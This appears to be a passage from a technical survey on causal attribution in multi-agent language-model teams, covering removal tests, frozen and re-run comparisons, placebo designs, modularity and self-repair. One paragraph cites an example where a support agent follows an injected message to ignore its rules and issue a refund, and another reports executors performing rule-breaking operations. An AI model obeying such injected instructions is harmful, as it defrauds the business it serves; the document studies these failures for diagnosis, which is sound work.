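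With Phi-4, when all the later agents could see the problem, replacing the first agent's message with an uninformative line left accuracy at 79.2%, compared with 82.5% when the message was intact. By this measure, the first agent contributes about 3 points. In the strict pipeline, the later agents can't see the problem, so the same replacement would leave them without the question. Bu and colleagues didn't run that condition, but accuracy would presumably fall from 83.3% to nearly zero. The first agent's measured contribution would therefore depend heavily on whether the later agents can see the problem, even though it does the same job in both pipelines.

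On Qwen3-14B, the uninformative line lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 57.5% even though the later agents could see the problem. So shared information reduces the drop in accuracy when a message is lost, but how much it helps depends on the model.

*PACE* (2026) distinguishes teams whose members all have the same evidence from teams whose members each hold a part of it. Messages can add evidence only in the second kind of team, although they may still help agents reason in the first. In one of the paper's test problems, five agents choose among four candidates. Every agent's own evidence favours the wrong candidate by 6 points, but the combined evidence favours the right one by 38 points to 32. Removing an agent from such a team could take away evidence that no one else has, which the remaining agents could not recover however skilled they were.

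Shared skills should similarly help the remaining agents recover. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) removed specific kinds of content from agents' messages. Removing the reasoning lowered performance by 15.87% in sequential teams whose agents had distinct roles. In sequential teams of identical agents, removing answers or reasoning could improve performance, by up to 17.13%. An agent that can do another agent's work needs that agent's reasoning less. The workarounds in Magentic-One also relied on the remaining agents having another way to do the job.

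In the invented example of the council's report team, the researcher's leave-one-out effect would be −6 points if the checker had its own search tool and −30 if it did not. Experimenters who report a leave-one-out effect should therefore also report which tools the remaining agents had and whether they could see the original task and sources.

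## Can an agent's own effect be separated from the others' adaptation?

An experimenter can partly separate an agent's own effect from the others' adaptation by running the altered team twice, once with the other agents free to respond and once with their recorded messages held fixed. The gap between the two scores estimates how much the other agents' responses helped or hurt. These quantities are clearly defined but hard to measure, because recorded messages can stop making sense in an altered conversation and each re-run involves new random choices.

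### Messages as functions of what an agent read

A structural causal model describes a system as a list of variables. Each variable has a function that computes its value from other variables and a chance term. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use such models for teams whose agents act over several steps. For the council's report team, a simple version would be:

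notes = f₁(question, chance₁)

draft = f₂(question, notes, chance₂)

verdict = f₃(question, draft, chance₃)

report = f₄(draft, verdict, chance₄)

The verdict includes any corrections, and the writer produces both the draft and the report. The chance terms cover whatever makes a model respond differently to the same text.

Removing the researcher replaces f₁ with a constant, "no notes". In this model, the other three functions stay the same, an assumption called interventional modularity. The checker can still send a different verdict, because it reads a different draft. In this notation, in-context adaptation is a change in a function's output caused by a change in its input.

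An experimenter can set a message in two ways. A hard intervention fixes it to a chosen value, such as an empty page. A natural intervention sets it to what the agent would have written in another situation, for example, with the notes present. A frozen comparison combines the two by deleting the notes and giving the writer the verdict from the intact run.

### The same removal, frozen and re-run

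Suppose the checker normally approves the draft without searching, and the intact team has a success rate of 0.80. The experimenter removes the researcher and runs the team in two ways. In the re-run comparison, the checker reads the weak draft, searches for the figures and corrects them, and the team scores 0.70. In the frozen comparison, the writer receives the checker's recorded approval, so nobody corrects the draft, and the team scores 0.40.

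Total loss: 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

Loss without the checker's adaptation: 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40

Compensation: 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

A leave-one-out test would measure only the loss of 0.10. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) found the same problem in teams that exchange internal numerical states, where similar overall effects could come from components that worked against each other.

Compensation is hard to interpret as a share of the total effect here, because the share would be 0.30 / 0.10, or 300%. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) had planned to rank the steps of an agent's run by such a share before noticing the problem, and now leaves the share undefined when the frozen effect is larger than the total effect or has the opposite sign.

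The result also depends on which messages the experimenter freezes. The writer produces a new report in both comparisons above, so the 0.30 measures only the checker's adaptation. If the experimenter froze the final report as well, the score would stay at 0.80 whatever happened to the researcher.

Frozen messages can also contain the removed agent's work. If the checker's recorded verdict had quoted the researcher's figures, the writer could have copied them from there, and the comparison using frozen messages would understate the loss. Freezing is therefore most informative when the frozen messages contain little of what the removed agent supplied.

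### Why the parts don't simply add up

One might expect the total effect to be the frozen effect plus the effect of the other agents' responses. Whether it is depends on how one measures the responses. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show this for a change to one agent's action, and the council example illustrates it with one more invented number:

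| Researcher's notes | Checker's verdict | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Present | As when the notes are present | 0.80 |
| Missing | As when the notes are present | 0.40 |
| Missing | As when the notes are missing | 0.70 |
| Present | As when the notes are missing | 0.82 |

For the last row, the experimenter restores the notes but inserts the verdict that the checker wrote without them, including the figures it found. The table gives four effects:

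- The total effect is the change when the notes go missing and the checker responds: 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10.
- The agent-carried effect (in the paper, the "total agent-specific effect") is the change from the responses alone, with the notes still there: 0.82 − 0.80 = +0.02.
- The state-specific effect is the change with the responses frozen: 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40.
- The reverse state-specific effect starts from the altered team and restores the notes while keeping the new responses: 0.82 − 0.70 = +0.12.

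In the paper, the "state" is the environment that the agents act on. Here, the text available to the writer takes its place. The theorem is

total effect = agent-carried effect − reverse state-specific effect

which gives 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10. Adding the agent-carried and frozen effects gives 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38, which is wrong. The checker's searches are worth 0.30 when the notes are missing but only 0.02 when they are present, and the simple sum counts them at 0.02. It would be right only if the responses were worth the same in both situations.

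The earlier calculation, −0.40 + 0.30 = −0.10, is also valid because it uses the value of the searches when the notes are missing. That value is the one to use for measuring compensation. The agent-carried effect measures how the new responses would affect a team that had lost nothing.

### A patient and a grid world

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their decomposition on a simulation in which a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI recommends a treatment at each step, and the clinician can overrule it. In one failed run, they estimated an 82% chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given a drug to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

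The later decisions of the clinician and the AI accounted for 0.374 of this effect. Undoing the new treatment's influence on the patient, while keeping those later decisions, would lower the chance of success by about 0.446, so the reverse state-specific effect is about −0.446. Subtracting it from the first part gives the total effect, 0.374 − (−0.446) = 0.820.

They then used Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, and the AI received the larger part. They suggest that the clinician should carry 73.5% of the blame for the original choice if the clinician could not have predicted how the AI would respond. The other 26.5% corresponds to the AI's later responses.

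The two agents' separate effects also cannot be added to get their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed runs, the sum of the clinician's effect and the AI's effect differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

The agents in the sepsis simulation were not language models, but the second experiment used a language model as a planner. It told two other agents, trained by reinforcement learning, which objects to pick up in a grid world and where to deliver them. The experimenters forced one of these agents to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The theorem held, but the agent-carried and frozen effects did not add up to the total effect.

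The planner received no credit for the agent-carried effect, even though it had changed its instruction, because it can't move objects itself and the other agent's new moves already included that agent's reaction to the instruction. An orchestrator that acts only through messages could also score zero while redirecting the whole team. The score measures whose actions reached the environment, so it would not reliably show which agents adapted.

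Measuring the effect that passes through a single agent is harder, because freezing the others changes what that agent responds to. If the experimenter fixed the AI's later recommendations and let only the clinician respond, the clinician would be reacting to an AI that ignored the patient's new condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by using three versions of events. In the first, everyone responds to the new action. In the second, the original action stands. The third also keeps the original action, but takes the clinician's decisions from the first version and the AI's from the second.

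These calculations estimate what would have happened in one particular run, which requires assumptions about chance. Two causal models can match on all observable data and still give different answers for that run. The two papers assume that the chance terms are independent and that each variable moves in only one direction as its chance term increases ("noise monotonicity"). Both assumptions are easier to defend for a simulator than for a language model.

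Averages over many runs need less, but the council example still poses a difficulty because the missing notes change the draft, which affects both the verdict and the report. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that in such cases the data cannot determine the usual direct and indirect effects through the later variable (here, the verdict) alone, even if researchers observe the earlier one (the draft). It describes an alternative, "interventional" effects, based on randomised values of the later variable. In the council example, the experimenter could draw the frozen verdict at random from several intact runs on the same question. Interventional effects add up to a quantity closely related to the average total effect, but not necessarily equal to it.

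### When frozen messages stop making sense

A checker's recorded verdict might read "the figures match the researcher's notes", although the altered team has no researcher and no notes. This may confuse the writer, or lead it to look for the notes or invent them. The frozen score then includes the effect of an incoherent conversation.

Mahale proposes measuring how likely each frozen message would be in its new context. The test case is an invented chain of four steps, each producing 0 or 1. The second step is a retrieval, and the fourth copies the second's result 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of those two results. The first and third steps don't affect the other steps or the outcome.

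When Mahale changed the retrieval's result and froze the fourth step, that step would otherwise have produced the frozen value only about 10% of the time. With copying at 99%, this fell to 1%. Freezing is therefore least realistic for agents that follow their input most closely. Pooling these cases with those in which the retrieval's result happened to stay the same hides the problem, because the pooled figure is about 50% whatever the rate of copying.

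In the council example, the experimenter could repeatedly show the checker the draft written without notes and count how often the checker approves it. If the checker almost never does, the score of 0.40 describes a team that would rarely exist. The score can still serve as a reference point for the value of the checker's response.

### When a re-run changes more than the removed agent

Re-running a team without one agent lets the others adapt, but it also resamples their random choices, which can change the result even if the removal had no effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) gives an example from a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. One agent, the Diagnostician, determines the ranking. The experimenters removed each of three later agents in turn and re-ran the system on 624 patients. None of these agents could affect the ranking, yet the share of patients whose correct disease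 came first changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points because the Diagnostician's answers varied randomly between runs.

One remedy is to start every version of a run from the same recorded conversation, so that differences in the earlier agents' reports can't affect the comparison. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) does this when testing parts of a team's decision process. It records everything before the targeted step and continues from there in three versions: intact, damaged, and damaged then restored. Random choices after that point can still differ between versions.

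Mahale's chain shows why this matters for finding the cause of an outcome. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the fourth step both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when each step is drawn again:

| Step | Later steps use new random choices | Later steps reuse the original ones | Later steps frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
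| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Copies the retrieval | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random choices, the useless first step appears to matter as much as the retrieval, because rerunning the chain from the first step also redraws the retrieval. More repetitions would not remove this false effect. Reusing the original choices does remove it, but a zero from one run still doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the retrieval instead of copying it, so the retrieval and the fourth step cancel in the average and the retrieval's measured effect is exactly zero.

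Reusing random choices is also difficult with real language models. Even if two runs use the same random number to pick a token, a slightly different prompt can shift the probabilities so that the same number gives a different token. In Mahale's simulation with only 32 possible tokens, two distributions that overlapped by 82% gave the same token 41% of the time. A better way of pairing the draws raised this to the full 82%, but it needs the probabilities from both runs.

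Matching meaning may be a better aim than matching tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) compares answers by meaning, using categories such as the kind of action an agent chose. Its method kept the imagined answers closer in meaning to the original ones than token-level methods did, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities.

### What a replay has to restore

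*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out when replaying a team from a record gives an unbiased answer. The record must contain everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks. If one component is random, the experimenter can sample it again instead, which adds noise. The answer is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if something relevant is neither recorded nor sampled again, such as a website that has since changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey, identifies irreversible actions as another obstacle.

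One method replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written, then lets the later agents continue from each one to the end. In a team where one agent planned a solution and another carried it out, ranking the alternatives with four continuations per message was almost as consistent as using sixteen. The four-continuation ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a sixteen-continuation ranking, compared with 0.73 between two sixteen-continuation rankings. A model trained to predict the messages' value reached only 0.29.

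This measures the value of a particular message, whereas removing the agent measures the value of having it at all. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting a message shifts what later agents read by an amount that extra runs cannot reduce. This shift biases comparisons between messages, but it is part of the effect a developer wants to measure when testing how the system behaves without the agent.

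### Resampling and the point of commitment

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tries to find which step of a run caused a failure. The basic operation resamples one step from the same model, with the same prompt and history, and lets the run continue. Shah calls this a null intervention because only chance can make the new step differ from the original. If the outcome often changes, it was sensitive to the decision at that step or to something after it.

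Because resampling an early step also resamples every later one, Shah adds a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose measured effect is clearly different from zero. Resampling after that step no longer rescues the run.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund the money, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The method's rule selects the decision rather than the tool call, which only carries it out. Shah checked the method on small synthetic models with known causes and demonstrated it on this single agent with simulated tools, but none of these tests involved a team of agents.

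The rule also identifies the step where the outcome became fixed, which may not be the step that mattered most. When Mahale applied it to 60 runs of the four-step chain, it chose the copying step every time, although retrieval had the largest effect under the original random choices in 52 of them. In a team, the rule could similarly select the writer who finalises a report instead of the researcher whose false figure ruined it.

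### Two kinds of placebo

Some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a paired placebo. It restores a failed run to a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with a proposed correction, and lets the agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the correction's.

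Replaying the original action at randomly chosen steps, as a placebo, led to success in 27.7% of the continuations, even though every recorded run had failed. The chance of recovery also depended on the step. At the steps that the best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, chose to correct, the placebo succeeded only about 4.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the model's corrections. The placebo therefore has to start at the same step as the intervention, because a single average recovery rate would be the wrong baseline. These experiments tested single agents doing simulated office work for an online shop.

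Another kind of placebo keeps the form of an intervention but removes its content. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tested a repair for single agents that were acting on out-of-date observations. Refreshing the observation produced a net gain of nine successful tasks out of 65, and a refresh without the content produced a net gain of seven. Most of the benefit apparently came from the interruption, though a difference of two tasks is too small to estimate the value of the content precisely.

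*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used content-free messages in teams where two specialists and a coordinator advised a fourth agent, the executor. The executor could carry out an office operation directly, check the required conditions first, or do nothing. Zhu recorded the advisers' work once and then varied only what the executor received.

| What the executor received | Operations that broke a rule | Success when the operation was allowed |
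|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| A neutral message in the same format | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| No message | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Even an uninformative message made the executor somewhat more likely to act. A removal test that deletes a message therefore mixes the effect of losing its content with the effect of receiving no message. The executor also chose differently in 7.3% of cases when Zhu repeated the same prompt. The executor took only one action and no other agent responded to it, so the experiment isolates a message's effect on its reader but cannot measure how a team adapts afterwards.

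### A design with four arms

The frozen and re-run comparisons need a placebo because only the re-run asks the checker to answer again. An experimenter can cross the two changes, with the writer working afresh in every arm so that its random choices affect all four in the same way. The scores extend the invented example:

| | Checker's recorded verdict | Checker answers again |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | Intact: 0.80 | Placebo: 0.78 |
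| No notes | Frozen: 0.40 | Re-run: 0.70 |

Each difference has its own meaning:

- Frozen minus intact, −0.40, is the effect of losing the researcher when the checker doesn't respond.
- Re-run minus placebo, −0.08, is the effect of losing the researcher once the checker has responded.
- Placebo minus intact, −0.02, is the effect of asking the checker again when nothing is missing.
- Re-run minus frozen, +0.30, combines the checker's response to the missing notes with the effect of asking it again.

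Compensation is the last difference minus the one before it:

0.30 − (−0.02) = 0.32

The correction is small here, but it could be large if the experimenter had kept only successful runs, since some of those would fail if repeated. Keeping only failed runs creates the opposite bias.

If the experimenter runs each arm once on 100 tasks and the arms are independent, the loss of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be chance. The compensation of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.09 and would be clearly detectable. A team can therefore show no significant loss from removal while one of its agents is doing a lot of extra work.

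Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to test the team with the notes replaced by neutral text of the same length, as well as with the notes deleted. This would separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a missing message. The second is to insert the checker's new verdict into the team that still has its notes. This would give the score of 0.82 in the earlier table, and subtracting the intact score of 0.80 would give the agent-carried effect, +0.02. None of this requires asking an agent to imagine that a colleague is absent.

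### Has anyone run all four?

No published study of language-model teams appears to have run all four arms for the removal of an agent, though several have run some of them. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* has a restored version that works much like a placebo, but all its versions let the later agents respond. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which rewrote one player's speeches in a hidden-role game, also let later agents respond. It replayed each day of the game from the same stored responses, with and without the rewriting, and ran the unchanged replay twice to measure chance variation.

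*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) combines tests on matched outputs with tests that let play continue, because a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on. However, its interventions target the models' internal representations and leave every agent in the game.

A pipeline experiment in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) comes closest to separating an agent's own effect from the others' adaptation. Four language-model modules handled requests to an online shop: one rewrote the request, one planned, a router chose the tool, and one wrote the reply. Yoon and Kim used outputs from a stronger model to correct the messages before a given module. That module then answered again in the "refresh" version but kept its original answer in the "frozen" version. The modules after it ran again in both.

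They scored each run with a failure index, where lower is better. On 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini, letting the router answer again lowered the index by 1.01 on average compared with freezing the router. By comparison, runs with the right first action scored 2.8 points lower than runs with the wrong one. The router's response to better input therefore substantially improved the score.

Yoon and Kim call a module a "compensator" on a task if answering again reduces failure in this way, and the router met that definition on 491 of the 500 tasks. This result fits better with a router whose performance depends on how good its input is than with their interpretation, that the router absorbs errors from earlier modules. A router that fully absorbed those errors would already have answered well in the original run, so correcting its input would have changed little.

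Their comparison of the two versions also has no placebo run in which the router answers again from its original input, so part of the gain could come from the second attempt. Because they corrected the earlier messages instead of removing them, the experiment shows how an agent uses better information, but not how much it would compensate for missing information.

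## Do these tests show whether agents are separate mechanisms?

Agents are separate mechanisms if changing one doesn't change how the others work. A team's score can't show whether this is true, because removing an agent can lower the score a lot, a little or not at all, whether the agents are separate or entangled. The answer also depends on what "how the others work" means. Removing one agent can change the job another does in the team, but it almost never changes the rule by which the other agent's model, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, turns input text into output text.

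### What makes two mechanisms distinct

The idea of interventional modularity comes from philosophers who understand causes as things people can use to change their effects. Hausman and Woodward used this view in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999) to defend a basic assumption of causal statistics. Woodward's criterion for telling mechanisms apart, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), is that distinct mechanisms should be "changeable (in principle) independently of one another" (quoted in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, 2020).

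*Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) quotes a fuller account of what a good model of a mechanism must do. The model must divide the mechanism into organised parts and describe each part's behaviour with a generalisation that still holds when someone intervenes. It must be possible to change each generalisation without changing the others. The model must also show how the overall output would vary if someone altered a part or its input.

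Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the formula. Let x(j) be the output of component j, and Pa(j) the outputs that it depends on. The probability of a full set of outputs is a product with one term per component:

p(x(1), …, x(N)) = Π p(x(j) | Pa(j))

If an experimenter alters component i, only its term changes. A prime marks what is new:

p′(x(1), …, x(N)) = p′(x(i) | Pa′(i)) × Π p(x(j) | Pa(j)), for all j other than i

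In Lange and Kording's example, turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it.

A component's output can change a great deal while its term stays the same. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, works through a system of three equations:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = αX₁ + N₂

X₃ = γX₁ + βX₂ + N₃

The N terms are independent noise with a variance of 1. If α, β and γ are all 1, X₃ has a variance of 6. If an experimenter replaces the second equation with fresh noise of the same kind, X₂ no longer depends on X₁. The variance of X₃ then falls to 3, although the equation for X₃ is unchanged. Someone who recorded only X₃ might wrongly conclude that its mechanism had changed.

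Lange and Kording distinguish this kind of independence from statistical independence, which means that learning about one mechanism gives no information about another. Agents that run on the same model usually lack statistical independence, because if one misreads a certain kind of question, the others probably will too. But an experimenter can still rewrite one agent's prompt without changing the others, so shared mistakes are not evidence against modularity.

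### Can every mechanism be changed on its own?

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that all causal systems are modular. In a toaster, a lever moves the rack that holds the bread and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster can move the rack separately, but the lever still causes the rack to move. Similarly, if an engineer sealed a device so that nobody could alter one step without disturbing all the rest, it would be strange to conclude that its steps don't cause one another.

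Cartwright mainly disputes the claim that every effect has some cause of its own, which differs from the requirement in the formula. But Cartwright also sees no reason to assume that it is always possible to replace one causal law and keep the others.

According to Cartwright, Daniel Hausman replies that a complete cause includes the conditions that help it work. On this view, the rack has a cause of its own, because the bolt helps the lever move the rack but plays no part in breaking the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the device this kind of toaster, and that loosening it would produce a different system. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright's later comments had exposed gaps in their argument and restated it, but rejected some of the criticisms.

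The dispute has a practical counterpart in agent teams, where message routes often run through the orchestrator, so deleting it also disconnects the workers from one another. Unlike the owner of a sealed device, a programmer can usually keep the routes and change only the model. In Lu and colleagues' teams, replacing the orchestrator's model did far less harm than removing the orchestrator. How separable an agent is therefore depends partly on which changes the software allows.

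Cartwright adds that researchers can measure an effect without a perfectly clean intervention. Taking a drug can help patients simply because they feel cared for, so medical researchers give the control group a placebo that has the same effect, rather than looking for a way to give the drug without it. In an agent team, replacing a message with a neutral one instead of deleting it provides a similar control.

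### An agent's rule and its role

The case for applying modularity to language-model agents comes from analysis rather than experiments. In the council's report team, the checker's term in the formula is the probability of each possible verdict given the text it reads, which is determined by its weights and prompt. Removing the researcher changes the draft, but doesn't change the checker's probabilities for any given draft. At this level, modularity holds almost by construction, so a removal test provides little evidence for it.

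There are exceptions, because agents can affect one another through more than their messages. If the whole team shares a token budget, removing the researcher leaves more for the checker. Some software may also rewrite the remaining agents' prompts when the list of members changes. Experimenters sometimes change prompts themselves. In the tests of InteractGen, the agent that took over a missing role received an extra prompt. Adding a prompt as well as removing an agent changes two terms in the formula, so the result can't show the effect of removal alone.

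Agents' roles are not always modular, because changing one role can change another. For example, a checker that normally compares the figures in a draft with their sources might look for the figures itself if the researcher agent is removed.

Researchers can test modularity by describing an agent's role from intact runs, then using that description to predict what the agent will do after they remove another agent. If they can instead expand the description whenever the agent does something unexpected, no result could count against modularity. For example, if a checker starts finding figures itself, they could redescribe its role as "compare the figures with their sources, or find the figures if there are no sources".

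For example, suppose the intact team's checker searches on 10% of drafts with sources and 90% of drafts without them. After the researcher agent is removed, every draft lacks sources and the checker searches 90% of the time. It treats drafts without sources as it did before, so its role hasn't changed in any important way. If the intact team never produces drafts without sources, the experimenter can insert some. If the checker searches on 30% of the inserted drafts but 90% of similar drafts after the removal, it must be responding to something other than the missing sources, perhaps a notice that the researcher is absent.

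A causal model also shouldn't mix the two levels. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the example of a model that includes both an object's colour and its exact shade. The model isn't modular, because nobody can change a red object to blue without also changing its shade. A diagram of a team that showed "the checker's role" and "the checker's messages" as separate components would have the same flaw, since an agent performs its role through its messages and actions. If the diagram failed a modularity test for this reason, we couldn't conclude anything about the team from that failure.

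### Teams that change between tasks

Some systems update their agents' prompts or memories after each task, so removing one agent can have lasting effects on the others. HiveMind, the stock-trading system, rewrites prompts, and G-Memory stores past experience.

Suppose the council's team writes 50 reports without a researcher, and the checker saves a note reminding itself to find its own figures. When the experimenter restores the researcher, the checker may keep looking for figures. If the note counts as something the checker reads, only the checker's input has changed, and its rule is the same. If the note counts as part of the checker, removing the researcher has changed another component. When a system updates its agents' weights, the rule changes, so the same prompt, memory and draft give different output probabilities.

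A removal test on a single task would miss lasting changes in the checker. An experimenter could test for them by giving the checker the same drafts before and after the 50 reports, then repeating the test with its original memory restored. If the difference disappears, the change was in the memory, but if it remains and is larger than the normal variation between runs, the prompt or weights must have changed.

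### What small and large effects can mean

A removal can have no effect on the score even when the agent contributes a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a case in which X affects Y both directly and through Z:

Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

If a = −bc, the two routes cancel, so changing X has no net effect on Y. X is still a direct cause of Y, because Y changes with X when Z is held fixed.

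The same would happen in the council's team if the checker's searches made up exactly for the missing notes.

Statisticians often assume that such cancellations don't happen, because they require an unlikely numerical coincidence. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, warns that this assumption is riskier with limited data, since two effects may cancel closely enough for a test to miss the difference. In an agent team, the cancellation may not be a coincidence, because a checker told to bring every report up to the same standard will tend to make up for whatever is missing.

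The table gives three explanations each for a small and a large effect, with an observation that would help to identify each one.

| Effect of removal | Possible explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Independence: the team made no use of the agent's work | Neutral text in place of its messages changes neither the score nor what the others do, and removing a second agent as well costs no more than removing that second agent alone |
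| Small | Redundancy: another agent was already doing the same work | Both agents do the work in intact runs, and removing both causes a large loss |
| Small | Compensation: another agent starts doing the work | Extra searches or calls appear after the removal, and the score falls when the others' recorded messages are held fixed |
| Large | Unique skill: no other agent can do the work | Giving another agent the missing tool or information restores the score, but simply forwarding messages does not |
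| Large | Broken route: messages no longer arrive | A simple program that forwards messages in the agent's place restores the score |
| Large | Lost vote: the group has one correct vote fewer | Recounting the intact team's recorded votes without the agent gives the same loss |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, an orchestrator may both forward messages and plan well. Replacing it with a program that only forwards messages would then restore only part of the score. A recount is also useful because it needs no new runs.

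None of the six explanations establishes whether the agents are modular. When a team loses an agent with a unique skill, the others may follow the same rules as before and fail because they lack what they need. Independence shows only that the others made no use of this agent on these tasks, so it is weaker evidence of separability than it seems. The four-arm design described earlier can measure compensation, but if the experimenter records only scores, it can't show whether the checker is following an old rule or a new one. To find out, the experimenter would have to compare the checker's behaviour on the same drafts.

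### When the remaining agents become re-coupled

Re-coupling makes it harder to tell whether agents are separate mechanisms, because a change in who influences whom can look like a change in the agents themselves. In the earlier debate example, agent A divided its attention between B and C. When the experimenter removed B, the weight of C's opinion in A's next answer rose from 0.125 to 0.5.

Whether this counts as a failure of modularity depends on how one describes A's rule. Removing B changed the rule if it was "give C's opinion a weight of 0.125", but not if it was "divide a fixed amount of attention among the colleagues who are present". Both descriptions may fit the intact team equally well, so a researcher who estimated fixed weights from intact debates could mistake an overly simple description of A for evidence that the agents are not separate mechanisms.

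To detect re-coupling, an experimenter could change C's message and measure how much A's answer changes, first with B present and then without B. A larger change without B would show that A has become more dependent on C. The experimenter would need to keep A's earlier answer the same in both tests, because a different starting answer might also affect how A responds.

Debates raise a further difficulty because influence can run in both directions. Lange and Kording give the example of dominoes in a ring. Each can knock over either neighbour, so which domino topples which depends on where someone pushes and in which direction. A single diagram with one-way arrows can't represent all the possibilities. In a debate, too, A may persuade C on one question and C may persuade A on the next.

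Researchers can apply the formula to a debate by treating each agent's message in each round as a separate variable, since a message can influence only later ones. Three agents and five rounds give 15 variables. In this description, the agents' rules remain modular under re-coupling. But a developer who wants to predict how a smaller team will perform still can't assume that influence measured in the intact team will hold after an agent is removed.

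### Self-repair inside a single network

Researchers who remove parts of a single language model have faced the same problem. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player was known for. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. They then measured how this changed the score of the model's preferred token, both with all the other layers' outputs frozen (the direct effect) and with the later layers free to respond (the total effect).

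Disabling a layer often lowered the preferred token's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost something they use. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower this score, lowered it less after the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the takeover by another attention layer after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads.

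Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar responses in several model families when they ran ordinary text through the models and disabled single attention heads, which are much smaller parts. If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

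Rushing and Nanda estimated that perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the running total by its size. Disabling a head often makes the total smaller, so the division makes what remains count for more. This raises the score even though no other part has taken over the head's work.

More of the apparent repair may have a similarly simple cause. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53% to 57% of the signal for the right verdict. Instead of only deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They measured how much each of 81 later components supported the right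 verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a "counterweight", meaning it opposes the core.

Suppose own is 0 and γ is −2. In the undamaged model, λ is 1 and the component contributes −2. If an experimenter neutralises the core, λ is 0 and the component contributes 0. This increase of 2 looks like compensation for the damage, but the component is following the same rule as before and has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

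Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that the opposition existed before the damage, at least for these components and this task. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, and measured only the token that gave the verdict, so their results don't show that all self-repair works this way. Normalisation, for instance, explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

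### What the comparison suggests for agent teams

The results suggest that experimenters should check what an agent did in the intact team before they describe its response to another agent's removal as compensation. For example, a strict reviewer might delete every claim it finds doubtful, including many correct ones from the researcher. Without the researcher, the draft contains fewer doubtful claims, so the reviewer deletes less. The report may then lose less content than expected, even though the reviewer has taken on no new work.

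Experimenters could also vary how much they remove, deleting a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the researcher's notes, and counting the checker's searches each time. If the searches increase in step with the missing figures, the checker is probably following a rule that it already used for small gaps. If it starts searching only when all the notes are gone, its response has a threshold. Deleting everything at once can't distinguish these patterns, and neither pattern would show that the checker's underlying rule had changed.

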